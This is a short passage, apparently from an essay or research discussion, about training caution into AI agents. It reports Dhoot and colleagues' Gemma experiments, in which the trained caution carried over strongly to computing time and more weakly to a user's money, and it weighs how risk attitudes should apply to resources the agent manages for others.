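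This defence is weaker when the agent manages other people's money, since those people may not share the principal's attitude but would bear its cost. It also doesn't settle how an agent should treat its own resources, which is the behaviour Dhoot and colleagues wanted to influence. In their experiments with the Gemma models, the trained caution carried over strongly to computing time but more weakly to a user's money. A user less cautious than the model might welcome the weaker effect on their money.
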